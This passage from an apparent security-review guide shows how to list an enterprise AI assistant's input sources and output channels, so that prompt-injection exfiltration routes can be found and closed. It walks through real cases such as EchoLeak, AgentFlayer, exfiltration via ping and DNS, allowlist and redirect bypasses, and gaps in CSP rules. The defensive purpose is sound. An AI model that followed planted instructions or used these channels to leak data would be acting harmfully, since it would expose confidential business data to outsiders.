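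The count depends on the entries in the table. If the firm lets a supplier save files in a shared project folder, outsiders can influence the documents too, and the count rises to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

Take the combination of mailbox, shared documents and rendered reply. The reviewer asks four questions:

1. Can an outsider get text from the mailbox into Fernhill's input? The mail server accepts outside mail, and the search code doesn't filter by sender. Yes.
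2. Can a contract be in the same input? Fernhill searches documents with the clerk's access rights, which include the contracts folder, and the code puts emails and documents together. Yes.
3. Would the model follow the planted instruction? The reviewer assumes that it would.
4. Can the model's text make the browser contact a server that the outsider can monitor? According to the design document, the page allows images only from the firm's own servers. But when the reviewer opens the live page and reads the rules that arrive with it, they also list an image-hosting service that the marketing team once used for a newsletter. Anyone can open an account there and see the full addresses that browsers request. Yes.

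The reviewer can now write the finding:

An outsider who emails a purchasing clerk can obtain text from any shared document that the clerk can open. The text leaves in the address of an image on a hosting service. The live page's rules permit that service, and we found no other control that blocks this route. We read the rules and the code on 5 October. We did not establish whether anyone has used the route.

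Removing the hosting service from the rules closes the image route, but the model could still write a link with the price in its address, and the clerk might click it. If the developers also display outside addresses as unclickable plain text, the reviewer can close all twelve combinations that end in the rendered reply, provided nothing else in the page contacts an outside server.

Removing a source can eliminate even more combinations. Without the mailbox, only 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 would remain, but the clerk needs Fernhill to read email. Developers can often block outside images without anyone missing them, which may be why vendors, as Willison observes, usually respond to these attacks by blocking the route by which data leaves.

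The reviewer can't close the twelve combinations that end in an invitation, because the firm wants Fernhill to invite outsiders. The firm could restrict invitations to an allowlist of known suppliers, which would stop a stranger from receiving the price, but Kelder could still receive another supplier's price. The firm needs a record of whatever remains open, as advocates of logging argue, and it at least knows from the review which log to pay for.

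A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot followed the same path, from an outsider's email through private data to the displayed reply. Willison (2025) summarises the report by the security researchers Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Copilot had a filter meant to display only links to approved internal addresses, but it missed links written in a less common format. The page also restricted images to an allowlist of addresses, but one Microsoft address on the list would forward a request to any server. An attacker could also tell Copilot not to mention the malicious email, so the reply's citations wouldn't have revealed it. A reviewer who had read only that Copilot filtered links and restricted images might have marked this path as closed. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

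### Grades of evidence

Fernhill's design document gave the wrong answer and the live page gave the right one. A reviewer should therefore record what kind of evidence supports each conclusion. From strongest to weakest, the kinds are:

| Evidence | Example from Fernhill | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced configuration | A live firewall rule that refuses all but listed hosts | A permitted host may pass data on |
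| Code | The function that turns the reply into a page | The server may run another version, or other code may avoid the function |
| Deployment records | An entry showing that a version went live on 3 September | Someone may have changed the server by hand since |
| Vendor documentation | The provider's page on cached search | It may be out of date or describe a different plan |
| Vendor assurance | A questionnaire answer that data "cannot leave" | The reviewer has nothing to check |

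A network rule is a stronger safeguard than a check in the code because it applies to every program behind it, including faulty or unreviewed ones. A check in the code covers only the cases its developers thought of. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let the `ping` command run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a planted instruction could hide a secret in the address that `ping` looks up.

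Even an enforced rule doesn't show that data is contained if the data can leave by a route the rule doesn't cover. When OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections to the internet. But the agents could use a shared service for fetching software packages, and that service could make requests on their behalf. A reviewer who had read only the rules for direct connections would have wrongly concluded that the agents couldn't reach outside servers.

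This is probably the most serious objection to the substitution argument, since "impossible" may only mean that the reviewer found no way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows a faulty implementation and doesn't prove that containment can't work. It also concedes that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Reviewers can respond by checking what each permitted service can itself send. Fernhill's application server connects only to the firm's calendar service when it creates an invitation, but the calendar service then emails people outside the firm.

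Research on audits of AI companies supports the lower grades. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on the company's statements and can't detect gaps between its documentation and its practice. At the next level, they base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence and check that the system they examined is the one the company deploys, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are representative.

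The evidence grade depends on what the reviewer saw. OpenAI's engineers can read the network rules behind Lockdown Mode, so their evidence counts as enforced configuration. A customer who reads about the same rules on the help page has vendor documentation.

### What a customer can't inspect

Fernhill's reviewers can read its code and most of the network rules, but they can't inspect the model provider's systems. A customer that buys a complete hosted assistant can usually inspect much less.

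*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as source code and documentation. An architecture review depends mostly on outside-the-box access, because an auditor can't learn from a model's weights which images a browser may load.

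Black-box access prevents an auditor from examining a system's components separately. If a customer plants a test instruction and no image loads, a network rule may have blocked the image, a filter may have detected the test, or the model may have ignored the instruction that time. Only the network rule would support a claim that the assistant cannot send data this way. Casper and colleagues also note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave.

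*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum auditors should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. A customer's test examines the product the customer uses, while a document may describe something else. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who say only that black-box access isn't enough.

Public documents fill few of the gaps. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for information on 30 widely used AI agents and found nothing public for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. Only four companies offered substantive comments when given four weeks to correct their entries. Customers may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, which the index wouldn't show.

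A vendor's audit report may not help either, because it may cover only the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Their own search began with 4,259 documents and ended with 58 on audits that examine how a system's parts work together. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. A customer should therefore check whether an audit covered the connectors and the displayed page.

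Customers can also create stronger evidence by setting limits on their own side. If a firm denies a hosted assistant write access to its calendar, the calendar service will reject the assistant's invitations whatever the vendor's code does. The firm can check that setting itself, so it no longer has to rely on the vendor's description for this route.

### The documentation that Annex IV requires

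For high-risk AI systems, EU law requires a written account of the architecture. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, a copy of the legal text. Several items bear on an architecture review:

- how the system interacts with outside hardware or software, including other AI systems
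- how the provider used, integrated or modified tools from third parties
- how the software components build on or feed into one another
- the cybersecurity measures in place
- relevant changes that the provider makes over the system's lifetime

The annex doesn't require a list of sources and output channels, and it doesn't mention retrieval, rendering or network destinations. A thorough provider could still use these headings to describe every connector and outside service, but another might describe how the mailbox connector feeds the model and leave out the images the reply can load.

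Customers may never see the documentation, because the European Commission's *Article 11* gives them no right to read it. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that assess compliance) the information they need. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The duty starts on the same dates as the logging duty and probably doesn't apply to Fernhill, for the same reason. If the firm began using Fernhill to rank job applicants, the firm would probably count as the provider and have to write the documentation itself. It would have to get the details of the model and the hosted search from its supplier.

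## Listing every source the assistant can read

The 36 combinations came from a list of five sources that any regular user of Fernhill could have written down. If the reviewer has missed a source, the count omits its combinations, and a route may look closed when an outsider can still get in through that source.

To build a more reliable list, the reviewer starts with the code that assembles the model's input and traces every value in that input back to its source. The reviewer then compares the result with connector settings, granted permissions, search indexes, tool registrations and network rules.

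### Tracing the input backwards

1. Find every place in the code that calls a model. Fernhill has one for answering questions, but it may have others that summarise long conversations or write memory notes.
2. For each call, list every value that the code puts into the request.
3. For each value, find the line that set it, then the lines that set the values used there, and so on.
4. Stop at fixed text in the code, or where data enters from a file, a database, another service or a person. Record that point as a source.
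5. Run the assistant, capture a few complete inputs, and match every passage in them to a recorded source.

Suppose each of Fernhill's inputs begins with a line giving the user's name, job title and office. The reviewer traces that line to the staff directory, which isn't among the five sources. Employees can edit their own job titles there, so the directory needs an entry too.

Sometimes the trace leads back to another model call. When a conversation gets long, Fernhill might have the model summarize the earlier messages and then send the summary in their place. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data-flow analysis for programs that call language models, notes that some analysis tools treat a model's output as opaque and so miss every data flow through the call. A reviewer listing sources should count everything that could enter the first call as a source for the second.

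Searching the summary for copied phrases can miss sources, because models routinely summarise and translate what they read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that a source can change what an assistant does without contributing any words, as when an assistant is instructed to run a certain tool if an email mentions "urgent". Asking the model where a passage came from doesn't work well either, because according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a model can't reliably tell the origin of content once several sources share one input.

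In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve agent harnesses, the software around a model, including Codex and Claude Code. Much as in the steps above, their tool searched each harness's code for sources, then ran the harness to confirm each one. It reported 282 sources open to the attacks they were studying, an average of more than 23 per harness. Some harnesses included the project's directory tree and recent Git commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) in the model's context. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project could therefore give the assistant the stranger's text before opening any files.

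Harnesses load some sources at launch and others later. For example, many agents support skills, which are short instruction files for particular tasks. The harness loads each skill's name and description first, and the full text only when the agent selects that skill. A reviewer who captured only the first input of a session would miss the full instructions.

### Comparing the trace with other evidence

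The trace can't reveal everything, because administrators can change what Fernhill reads without touching its code. Each further pass can add something:

| Evidence | What the reviewer might find in Fernhill | What this evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The line from the staff directory | Accounts and folders that administrators connect later |
| Connector settings | The purchasing team's shared mailbox, which an administrator connected in June | Text that reaches the input without a connector |
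| Granted permissions | Access to the employee's contacts | Whether any code uses that access |
| Search indexes | Text from contracts that the firm has since deleted | Sources that Fernhill searches live |
| Tool registrations | A currency converter, with its description and results | Who supplies the data behind the tool |
| Network rules | A mapping service that a software library contacts | Separate sources behind one permitted host |

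The reviewer then tries to explain every mismatch. If Fernhill has permission to read contacts but the trace contains no code that does so, either the developers asked for more than they needed or the reviewer has overlooked some code. In the first case, the developers can remove the permission, which is better than listing it.

If the code successfully reads a folder that the employee's permissions don't cover, Fernhill must be using another identity for that read, perhaps a service account with much wider access.

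An auditor who listed only the indexes that the firm's own staff set up would miss any that a vendor created automatically. For example, Microsoft automatically builds an organisation-wide semantic index for Microsoft 365 Copilot from text-based files in SharePoint Online, its document store. The index helps Copilot find related words as well as exact matches.

### Sources that are easy to overlook

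**Standing instructions and tools.** An agent puts its standing instructions at the start of every model call in a session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives the example of Codex, whose instructions for GPT-5 run to several hundred lines. The reviewer should find out who can edit these instructions, since some products let administrators or users add their own. The agent also sends the description of each registered tool, so an outside company that supplies a tool can put text into the input even if the model never uses the tool. Tool results are a separate source to list. For example, when Fernhill sends an invitation, the calendar service might return each guest's display name, which the guest chose.

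**Conversation history and saved memory.** A model call has no access to earlier calls, so the application must resend the relevant history. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes systems where this history includes some or all of the earlier tool requests and responses. A web page that Fernhill read for the clerk's first question could still be in the input for the tenth without being retrieved again, so there would be no new retrieval to log. Memory notes can bring the same text into a different conversation weeks later.

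**Attachments and metadata.** An attached file contains more text than its pages display. Fernhill's code might extract the file name, author field, comments, speaker notes or hidden spreadsheet columns along with the visible text. The reviewer can check by putting a distinctive word in each of these places and searching for it in the captured input.

**Link previews and cached copies.** When the clerk pastes an address into the chat, the application may automatically fetch the page's title and description. If it passes them to the model, the page's owner has put text into the model's input, even though the clerk never asked Fernhill to read the page. A cached copy may no longer match the original. If a supplier corrects a price on its website, Fernhill can keep reading the old price until the cache expires.

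**Other agents and the user's own application.** Some assistants give part of a job to another agent and read its report, and some share a memory with other agents. The reviewer should treat the report like any other model output and list whatever the other agent could read. The application may also add context, so the assistant may receive several pages of text when the user typed only six words. Microsoft says Copilot combines retrieved content with the user's working context, such as a current meeting, emails on a topic or last week's chats.

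### What to record for each source

An inventory that says only "mailbox: yes" doesn't help a reviewer decide whether an outsider can plant an instruction there. Each entry needs ten fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Owner | The person or team that can change the source's settings |
| Content | The kinds of material in it, including attachments and metadata |
| Access identity | The account that the assistant uses to read it |
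| Who can write to it | Everyone whose text can end up there, directly or through another system |
| Who can read it | Everyone who can open it, with or without the assistant |
| Trigger | The event that makes the assistant read it |
| Freshness | Whether the assistant reads the live source or a copy, and how old a copy can be |
| Deletion behaviour | What remains readable after someone deletes an item |
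| Evidence | The code, settings or test behind the entry |
| Date checked | The day on which the reviewer examined that evidence |

Here are the entries for two of Fernhill's sources:

| Field | Mailbox | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Mail administrator | Fernhill's developers |
| Content | Messages and attachments in every folder except junk | Short notes about the employee's work and preferences |
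| Access identity | The employee's own account, read-only | A service account that can open everyone's notes |
| Who can write to it | Anyone who can email the employee, including automated systems | Fernhill, at the employee's request or on the model's initiative, and therefore anyone whose text reaches a conversation |
| Who can read it | The employee, any delegates and the mail administrator | The employee, through a settings page, and developers with database access |
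| Trigger | Every question, even one that doesn't mention email | Every question |
| Freshness | Live search, with new mail included within a minute | Notes stay as written until someone edits them |
| Deletion behaviour | Deleted mail stays searchable in the bin for 30 days | Deleting a conversation leaves its notes in place |
| Evidence | Search code, live permission list, mail server's log of a test search | Code, database permissions, a captured input |
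| Date checked | 5 October 2026 | 5 October 2026 |

If a fault in Fernhill's code made it request another employee's email, the mail server would reject the request. The database would return another employee's notes, because the service account is allowed to read them all. Only a line in Fernhill's code selects the right person's notes, so the evidence that employees can't read one another's notes is weaker than the evidence that they can't read one another's mail.

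The firm can use the deletion fields to work out how to clean up after an attack. If the clerk deletes a planted email, Fernhill can still find it in the bin. Emptying the bin doesn't remove a note that Fernhill wrote after reading the email, and the note may not include its source. A note such as "Kelder's invoices now go to a new address" could have come from the clerk or from a fraudster.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, recommends storing each memory item's source type, time, author, supporting evidence and history of changes. It also recommends recording how the agent transformed the original material, for instance by summarising it. Without this information, a reviewer can check only the item's content.

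### Following write access through other systems

Outsiders can obviously write to a mailbox, but the permission list may not show that they can also write to other sources. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an example involving Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and Jira, a system companies use to track internal tasks. Cursor can read Jira tickets through a connector, and a developer might reasonably assume that colleagues wrote them.

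Many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from customer-support systems such as Zendesk. When a stranger emails the support address, Zendesk creates a ticket, and a synchronisation program copies the stranger's words into Jira. Jira's permission list would show the program's account, but not that anyone with an email address can write to Jira through it.

Zenity Labs tested the last part of this route. A researcher put instructions in a Jira ticket and got Cursor to find a secret in a code repository. The earlier copying step is an ordinary feature of the connected products, so the route is plausible, but a reviewer still needs to check whether a particular firm has enabled that feature. Cursor's developers said they knew about the issue and recommended connecting only to servers that access trusted content, which a customer can do only after tracing who writes the content.

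For each source, the reviewer can trace write access like this:

1. List every account that can add or change content.
2. For each account that a program uses, find out what the program copies and from where.
3. Repeat the first two steps for that system, until every chain ends with identified people or with the public.
4. Record the whole chain under "who can write to it".

Suppose Fernhill's firm has a public complaints form. The form creates an internal ticket, and every night a program exports the open tickets to a spreadsheet in the shared documents. Only employees can open that folder, and the reviewer had marked shared documents as closed to outsiders, but the entry should read "employees; anyone on the internet, through the complaints form, ticket system and nightly export".

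*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) divides sources at each moment into authenticated ones, such as logged-in users and system processes, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and outside files. One input can have several sources. The exported spreadsheet, for example, comes from both an authenticated export program and an unauthenticated member of the public. A permission check confirms the program's identity but does not identify who wrote the complaint.

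Disconnecting the whole source is rarely necessary. The firm could exclude the exported spreadsheet from Fernhill's search, or export only the ticket number, date and status. Either change would keep the complainant's words out of the shared documents that Fernhill reads.

### What the assistant may read and what it selects

Permissions determine the most that an assistant can read. Ranking, which orders search results by relevance, determines which of those items reach the model for a particular question. For one question to Fernhill, let P be the items that the access identity may open, C the items that its connectors and indexes cover, and R the items that its search selects. If the permission checks work, then

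R ⊆ P ∩ C

Suppose the clerk has permission to open 60,000 documents, and Fernhill's index covers 45,000 of them. For the question about the pumps, the search returns 50 documents and Fernhill passes the top five to the model. The inventory should record all 45,000 indexed documents, since a different question could bring any of them into the input, while a log should record the five passed for this question.

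*MemLineage* (2026) models an assistant's memory as a store of entries plus a recall step that selects a limited number of them for the next prompt. A planted note may therefore stay unread for months until someone asks a question that resembles it.

Ranking is a poor security control because outsiders can influence it. An attacker who expects the clerk to ask about Kelder can fill an email with the words "Kelder", "pumps" and "delivery" so that it ranks higher. Results also change when colleagues add documents or the developers update the search software. Even if a confidential contract never appeared in a hundred test searches, the reviewer can't remove it from the inventory, because a later search could return it.

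The permission limit is more dependable, though it may be wider than the firm intended. Microsoft says Copilot accesses only data that the user is authorised to access. Results from the organisation-wide index follow the same rule. But if someone has shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole firm, every employee is authorised to open it. Before Copilot, employees would have had to know the spreadsheet existed or happen to search for it, but Copilot may bring it up when they ask a question about pay.

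The reviewer should also check when the search applies permissions. If Fernhill's index copies them once a night, an employee who loses access to a folder at noon can still get answers from that folder until the next copy. The entry's freshness field should cover permissions as well as text.

### Automated discovery with Agent Scan

Fernhill's reviewer knows that Fernhill exists, but the firm may not know which assistants are installed on employees' own computers or what they connect to. Snyk's Agent Scan looks for them by searching the configuration files of known agents for skills and for tool servers that use MCP. It then retrieves the tools' descriptions and checks them for problems such as prompt injection.

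The documentation lists thirteen supported agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, though coverage varies by operating system. A security team can also run the scanner in the background at regular intervals and collect the results centrally. This is useful for an inventory because an employee can add a connector in a few minutes without telling anyone.

To get the tool descriptions from an MCP server on the same machine, Agent Scan has to start the server by running the command in its configuration file. If an attacker wrote that file, the scan could run the attacker's program. Snyk warns users about this, and in interactive use the tool shows each command and asks for consent before running it. Automated pipelines have to skip the consent prompt, using an option with "dangerously" in its name. For configurations from untrusted or third parties, Snyk recommends running the scan in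 a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

A careful user will decline to start unfamiliar servers. The scanner then records an error for each one and never retrieves its tool descriptions, so the inventory should list each declined server and mark its tools as unknown. Omitting these servers would hide the components that looked most suspicious.

Agent Scan also sends skills, agent applications, tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. A firm whose internal skills describe confidential procedures should consider this before scanning. Snyk says the tool doesn't store or log the contents or results of tool calls.

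An earlier version of the scanner, then called MCP-Scan, covered only servers that users had explicitly installed, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). A source list based on its scans would have left out the tools built into Cursor. The scanner would also have missed the attack through Jira, which relied on those tools. Snyk added support for them in August 2025.

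The scanner would be of limited use for Fernhill, which reads the mailbox through the firm's own code and isn't one of the supported agents. If Fernhill had an MCP configuration file, the reviewer could point Agent Scan at it, but would still have to find the staff directory and the complaints form through the manual passes. A clean report gives little information about sources the scanner doesn't look for.

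### Formats for component inventories

A small firm can keep its inventory in a spreadsheet, but one that has to exchange inventories with customers or suppliers may prefer a standard format that programs can read. Most current formats grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. Companies use SBOMs to check, for example, whether they run a library with a newly discovered flaw.

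CycloneDX is one of the two main formats. Its current standard is the second edition of ECMA-424, according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). CycloneDX can describe outside services, including their addresses, authentication requirements and trust boundaries, and the data's classification and direction of flow. Fernhill's reviewer could use these fields to record that confidential mail flows from the mail server to the application server.

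The author can also declare a part of the inventory complete, incomplete or unknown, which lets an audit account for servers that someone declined to scan. Citations record who contributed each piece of information and when, much like the evidence and date fields above. The published overview doesn't mention a field for who can write to a source, but the format allows extensions.

CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expects Ecma to approve it in December. This version may fit assistants better because it will describe what an agent is allowed to do, what it has been observed doing, and what it can access. An auditor could then investigate any difference between the agent's permitted and observed behavior.

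SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is the other main format. Its AI profile lists the software components and dependencies of an AI system. In January 2026, the project published a first release candidate of version 3.1, for testing only, with new profiles for services and operations (SPDX, 2026). *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists security for agentic AI in the plan for the second candidate. The project's news page showed no final release by 12 October 2026, so a firm that adopts 3.1 now may have to convert its records later.

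OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is extending both formats to cover agents. *Inspect with AgBOM* proposes fields for an agent's models, tools, knowledge sources and memory. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, and the SPDX version is marked "help wanted". The proposed memory fields include type, size, path and search settings. An engineer could use them to find Fernhill's notes, but none of them records that an outsider's email can lead to a new note.

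The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends that an AI inventory describe the data flow between components, including outside interfaces and web searches. Its list of minimum elements is voluntary, and the group says it is not exhaustive. The dataset elements mainly concern the data behind the model, such as training data, so a firm could document them thoroughly and still say little about what its assistant reads each day.

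Critics argue that any list of components is too static for this job. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged SBOMs and their AI equivalents against six questions an auditor might ask about an attack. They found that these lists can help partly with where the risk entered, but not with the other five questions, such as whether it persisted or what harm it caused. They gave full marks on all six to their own proposal, which links the inventory to records of what the agent did. They also chose the questions, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the low marks for SBOMs are fair because SBOMs weren't designed for reconstructing attacks.

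The list goes out of date whatever its format. OWASP proposes updating it whenever an agent, tool, MCP server, knowledge source, memory or model is added, removed or changes its capabilities. A new connector in Fernhill would prompt an update, but probably not someone in customer service switching on the nightly export of complaints, because the shared documents connector stays the same.

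## Listing every channel the assistant can emit through

Fernhill's list of output channels needs the same treatment as its list of sources. The reviewer closed the twelve combinations that end in the rendered reply, on the condition that nothing else in the page contacts an outside server, but nobody has checked that yet.

### Tracing the output forwards

After tracing data back from the model's input to list the sources, the reviewer lists the output channels by following whatever the model returns until a program displays, stores or sends it.

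1. Take the list of model calls from the source inventory. For each call, note everything that the code receives back, including text and tool calls.
2. Find every line that uses one of those values. One line may put the text on the page, another may save it in the conversation history, and a third may copy it into an error message.
3. Follow each copy until it reaches a person, leaves the firm's network or disappears. If the code stores a copy, find out which programs can open it later and continue from there.
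4. Wherever data can leave, write down which machine sends it and what makes that machine act.
5. Note every filter along the way, and whether it runs before or after the step that it should protect.

The second step can turn up channels that aren't in any list of tools. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives examples of programs that put model output into system commands, database queries, file paths and email templates. If Fernhill names each saved report after the model's summary, a file name could contain the contract price. Anyone who can list the folder could then read the price, even without permission to open the report.

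Search terms are easy to miss as an output channel because searching looks like reading. When the model writes a web search query, the search company receives every word of it. Web search is therefore on both lists, as a source for its results and an output channel for its query.

The trace through the code ends at the screen, but the data may go further. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *artificial intelligence insecure output handling* warns about people pasting an AI tool's output into scripts, terminals and administrators' consoles. Fernhill's clerk might paste a reply into an email to Kelder. The reviewer can't list every place staff might paste text, but can record that the reply reaches a person who can pass it on.

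### What triggers each channel

Channels with the same trigger usually have the same safeguards, so it helps to group them that way:

| Trigger | Channels | What could still stop the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A program displays the reply | Images, embedded pages, some diagrams, previews in messaging programs | The rules of the displaying program |
| The user clicks | Links, citations, suggested follow-up actions | The user, if the address is visible and looks wrong |
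| A server or tool acts | Web requests, code execution, email, invitations, messages to other agents, diagnostic logs | A permission, a network rule or a request for confirmation |
| Someone opens stored material later | Shared files, memory notes, saved conversations | The rules of whichever program opens it |

**On display.** The browser automatically fetches embedded pages, such as a map or video player shown inside another web page, just as it fetches images. Many chat programs also draw diagrams from a short text notation. Some notations allow images and links inside the diagram. Some programs send the whole text to an outside drawing service, so even a diagram that contains no web address can be an output channel.

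Messaging programs often fetch the title and picture of any web address in a message to show a preview. If the firm offered Fernhill inside such a program, the messaging company's servers might make that request, possibly before the clerk opened the message. The request would not pass through the clerk's browser or the firm's network.

**On a click.** *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the parts of a reply that an attacker might manipulate to make it look trustworthy, including links, recommended follow-up actions, citations and the details of retrieved documents. Fernhill's developers planned to display outside addresses as plain text. They need to do the same for citations and buttons if the model can choose where those lead.

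**By a server or tool.** Two tools in the same assistant can run under different limits. MITRE records a case involving Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding assistant in response to events in a GitHub project. The action could run system commands in isolation, without access to its stored credentials, but its file-reading tool ran outside that isolation and could read an API key. Depending on the configuration, the key could have left through a web request, a command, the GitHub connector or the job's own log.

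Diagnostic logs and support tickets are output channels to everyone who can read them, though developers rarely think of logs this way. Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a connector from Atlassian, the company behind Jira, that could read public support requests, open private material and post replies to those requests. A reviewer might record the destination as "our own ticket system", although the stranger who filed the request can read the reply.

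Messages to other agents also need entries, each with a reference to the receiving agent's own output channels. If Fernhill could hand a travel booking to an agent that sends email, Fernhill could in effect send email.

Saved output can send data later. Suppose Fernhill saves a meeting summary as a shared document, and the summary contains an image reference. On Friday a colleague opens the document in another program, which loads the image. Fernhill's page never displays the document, so the page's rules don't apply.

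The diagnostic log viewer can cause the same problem. If the viewer renders Markdown and an engineer opens a failed conversation in it, the engineer's browser may load an image that the clerk's browser blocked. An auditor who searched the network records for the minute of the clerk's question would miss this request, because it left days later from a different laptop.

Memory notes belong in this group too, because their contents can leave through any channel that is open in a later conversation.

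### Why a read-only web request sends data

A web request can send data out even if it only fetches a page and uploads nothing, though developers often call such requests "read-only". The server needs the page's address to return it, so anything written in the address reaches the server. Image requests work the same way. A model that can write the city in the address of a weather forecast could write a contract price there instead.

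The technical standard for web requests recommends that programs support addresses of at least 8,000 characters, so the address in one request can carry about a thousand words. A firewall rule that allows downloads and blocks uploads wouldn't stop that text from getting out, because the request is a download.

Data in the host name can leave even before a machine connects to the host, because the machine first looks up the host's numerical address, and that lookup can reach a name server that the domain's owner runs. The `ping` flaw in Claude Code worked this way. A firewall that refuses the later connection doesn't stop data sent in the lookup.

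Developers can reduce the risk by preventing the model from composing URLs. According to Willison, Anthropic's web fetch tool retrieves only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, results from the developer's tools, or earlier search and fetch results. Willison concludes that this defeats the common attack in which the model builds a URL containing stolen data. Anthropic's documentation still warns that some risk remains.

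An assistant can leak information through its choice of which existing addresses to request. MITRE records a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to request selected addresses from a set they controlled. They then reconstructed private data from the requests that reached their server.

The reviewer can estimate how much data could leave this way. If an outsider can get N addresses into the conversation and the tool may make k requests, the choice of addresses can convey about k × log₂ N bits. Willison's example of the Anthropic tool allows five uses, which with 1,000 addresses gives about 50 bits. That is enough for a six-digit price, which needs about 20 bits, but not for a page of the contract. The restriction therefore protects documents well, but prices and short codes less well.

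### What to record for each channel

Each channel gets an entry with nine fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Sender | The machine that makes the request or delivers the message |
| Trigger | Display, a click, an action by a server or tool, or the later opening of stored material |
| Destination | The hosts, accounts or people that the channel can reach |
| Who controls the destination | Everyone who can read what arrives there, including other customers of a shared service |
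| Capacity | How much one use can carry, and how often it can be repeated |
| User visibility | What the user sees before and after the transfer |
| Restriction | The rule or check that limits the channel, where it runs and at what point |
| Evidence | The code, settings or test behind the entry, with the date |
| Available record | The log that would show a transfer, and who holds it |

Which logs could record a transfer depends on which system sent it. In the ChatGPT case, MITRE notes that the requests came from OpenAI's infrastructure, not from the victim's computer or company network, so the company's web logs would have had no entry for them.

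Under "restriction", the reviewer should note whether the check blocks destinations or only scans for secrets. In the Claude Code Action case, the model left out a short part of the API key, so GitHub's secret scanner no longer detected it.

### How browser content rules work

For anything that a page loads, the main restriction is the page's Content Security Policy. Developers can write separate rules for separate kinds of content. When the page asks for an outside resource, the browser follows these steps:

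1. It identifies the kind of resource, such as an image, an embedded page or a connection that a script wants to open.
2. It looks for the rule for that kind. If the developers didn't write one, the browser uses a more general rule. If they didn't write that either, it allows the request.
3. It compares the address with the permitted hosts and with the permitted path on a host, if the rule gives one.
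4. It sends the request or refuses it.
5. If the server replies with a redirect, which is an instruction to go to another address, the browser checks the new address too.

The general rule, `default-src`, doesn't cover everything:

| Content | Specific rule | What applies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | `img-src` | `default-src` |
| Embedded pages | `frame-src` | `child-src`, then `default-src` |
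| Connections that scripts open | `connect-src` | `default-src` |
| Forms that the page submits | `form-action` | Nothing, so the browser allows them |
| Links that the user clicks | None | Nothing, so the browser follows them |

The order for embedded pages comes from *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the current version of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specification.

Fernhill's live page had a rule only for images. The function that turns the model's text into a page also left any HTML in place, so a reply could contain an embedded page from any server. The reviewer's condition wasn't met, because the contract price could still have leaked through the address of an embedded page even after the developers removed the image-hosting service and made outside links unclickable.

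The developers can close this gap by adding a `default-src` rule that blocks everything they haven't listed and by removing all HTML except simple formatting. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend much the same and advise against entries that allow every subdomain of a site.

These rules apply only in a browser that receives them with the page. If the same reply appears in a phone app, an email client or the engineers' log viewer, the reviewer needs to find out what each program loads.

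### Permitted domains, redirects and proxies

The reviewer should write a separate entry for each permitted domain, and for any redirect or proxy on it. Listing the destination as "approved hosts only" is too vague, because an approved host can forward data elsewhere or let strangers read it.

The reviewer asks who can read the requests sent to each permitted domain. Willison describes a weakness that the security company PromptArmor found in Antigravity, Google's program for writing code with AI agents. By default, Antigravity's browsing tool could visit only domains on a list, but the list included a site where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

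A list of allowed domains can also become unsafe without being changed. Salesforce allowed its assistant's page to load images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers registered it and showed that customer data could reach their server. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and then added a mechanism to stop its agent from generating links to untrusted domains. A reviewer who judged the list safe while Salesforce still owned the domain would have been right at the time, so each domain's entry needs the date it was checked.

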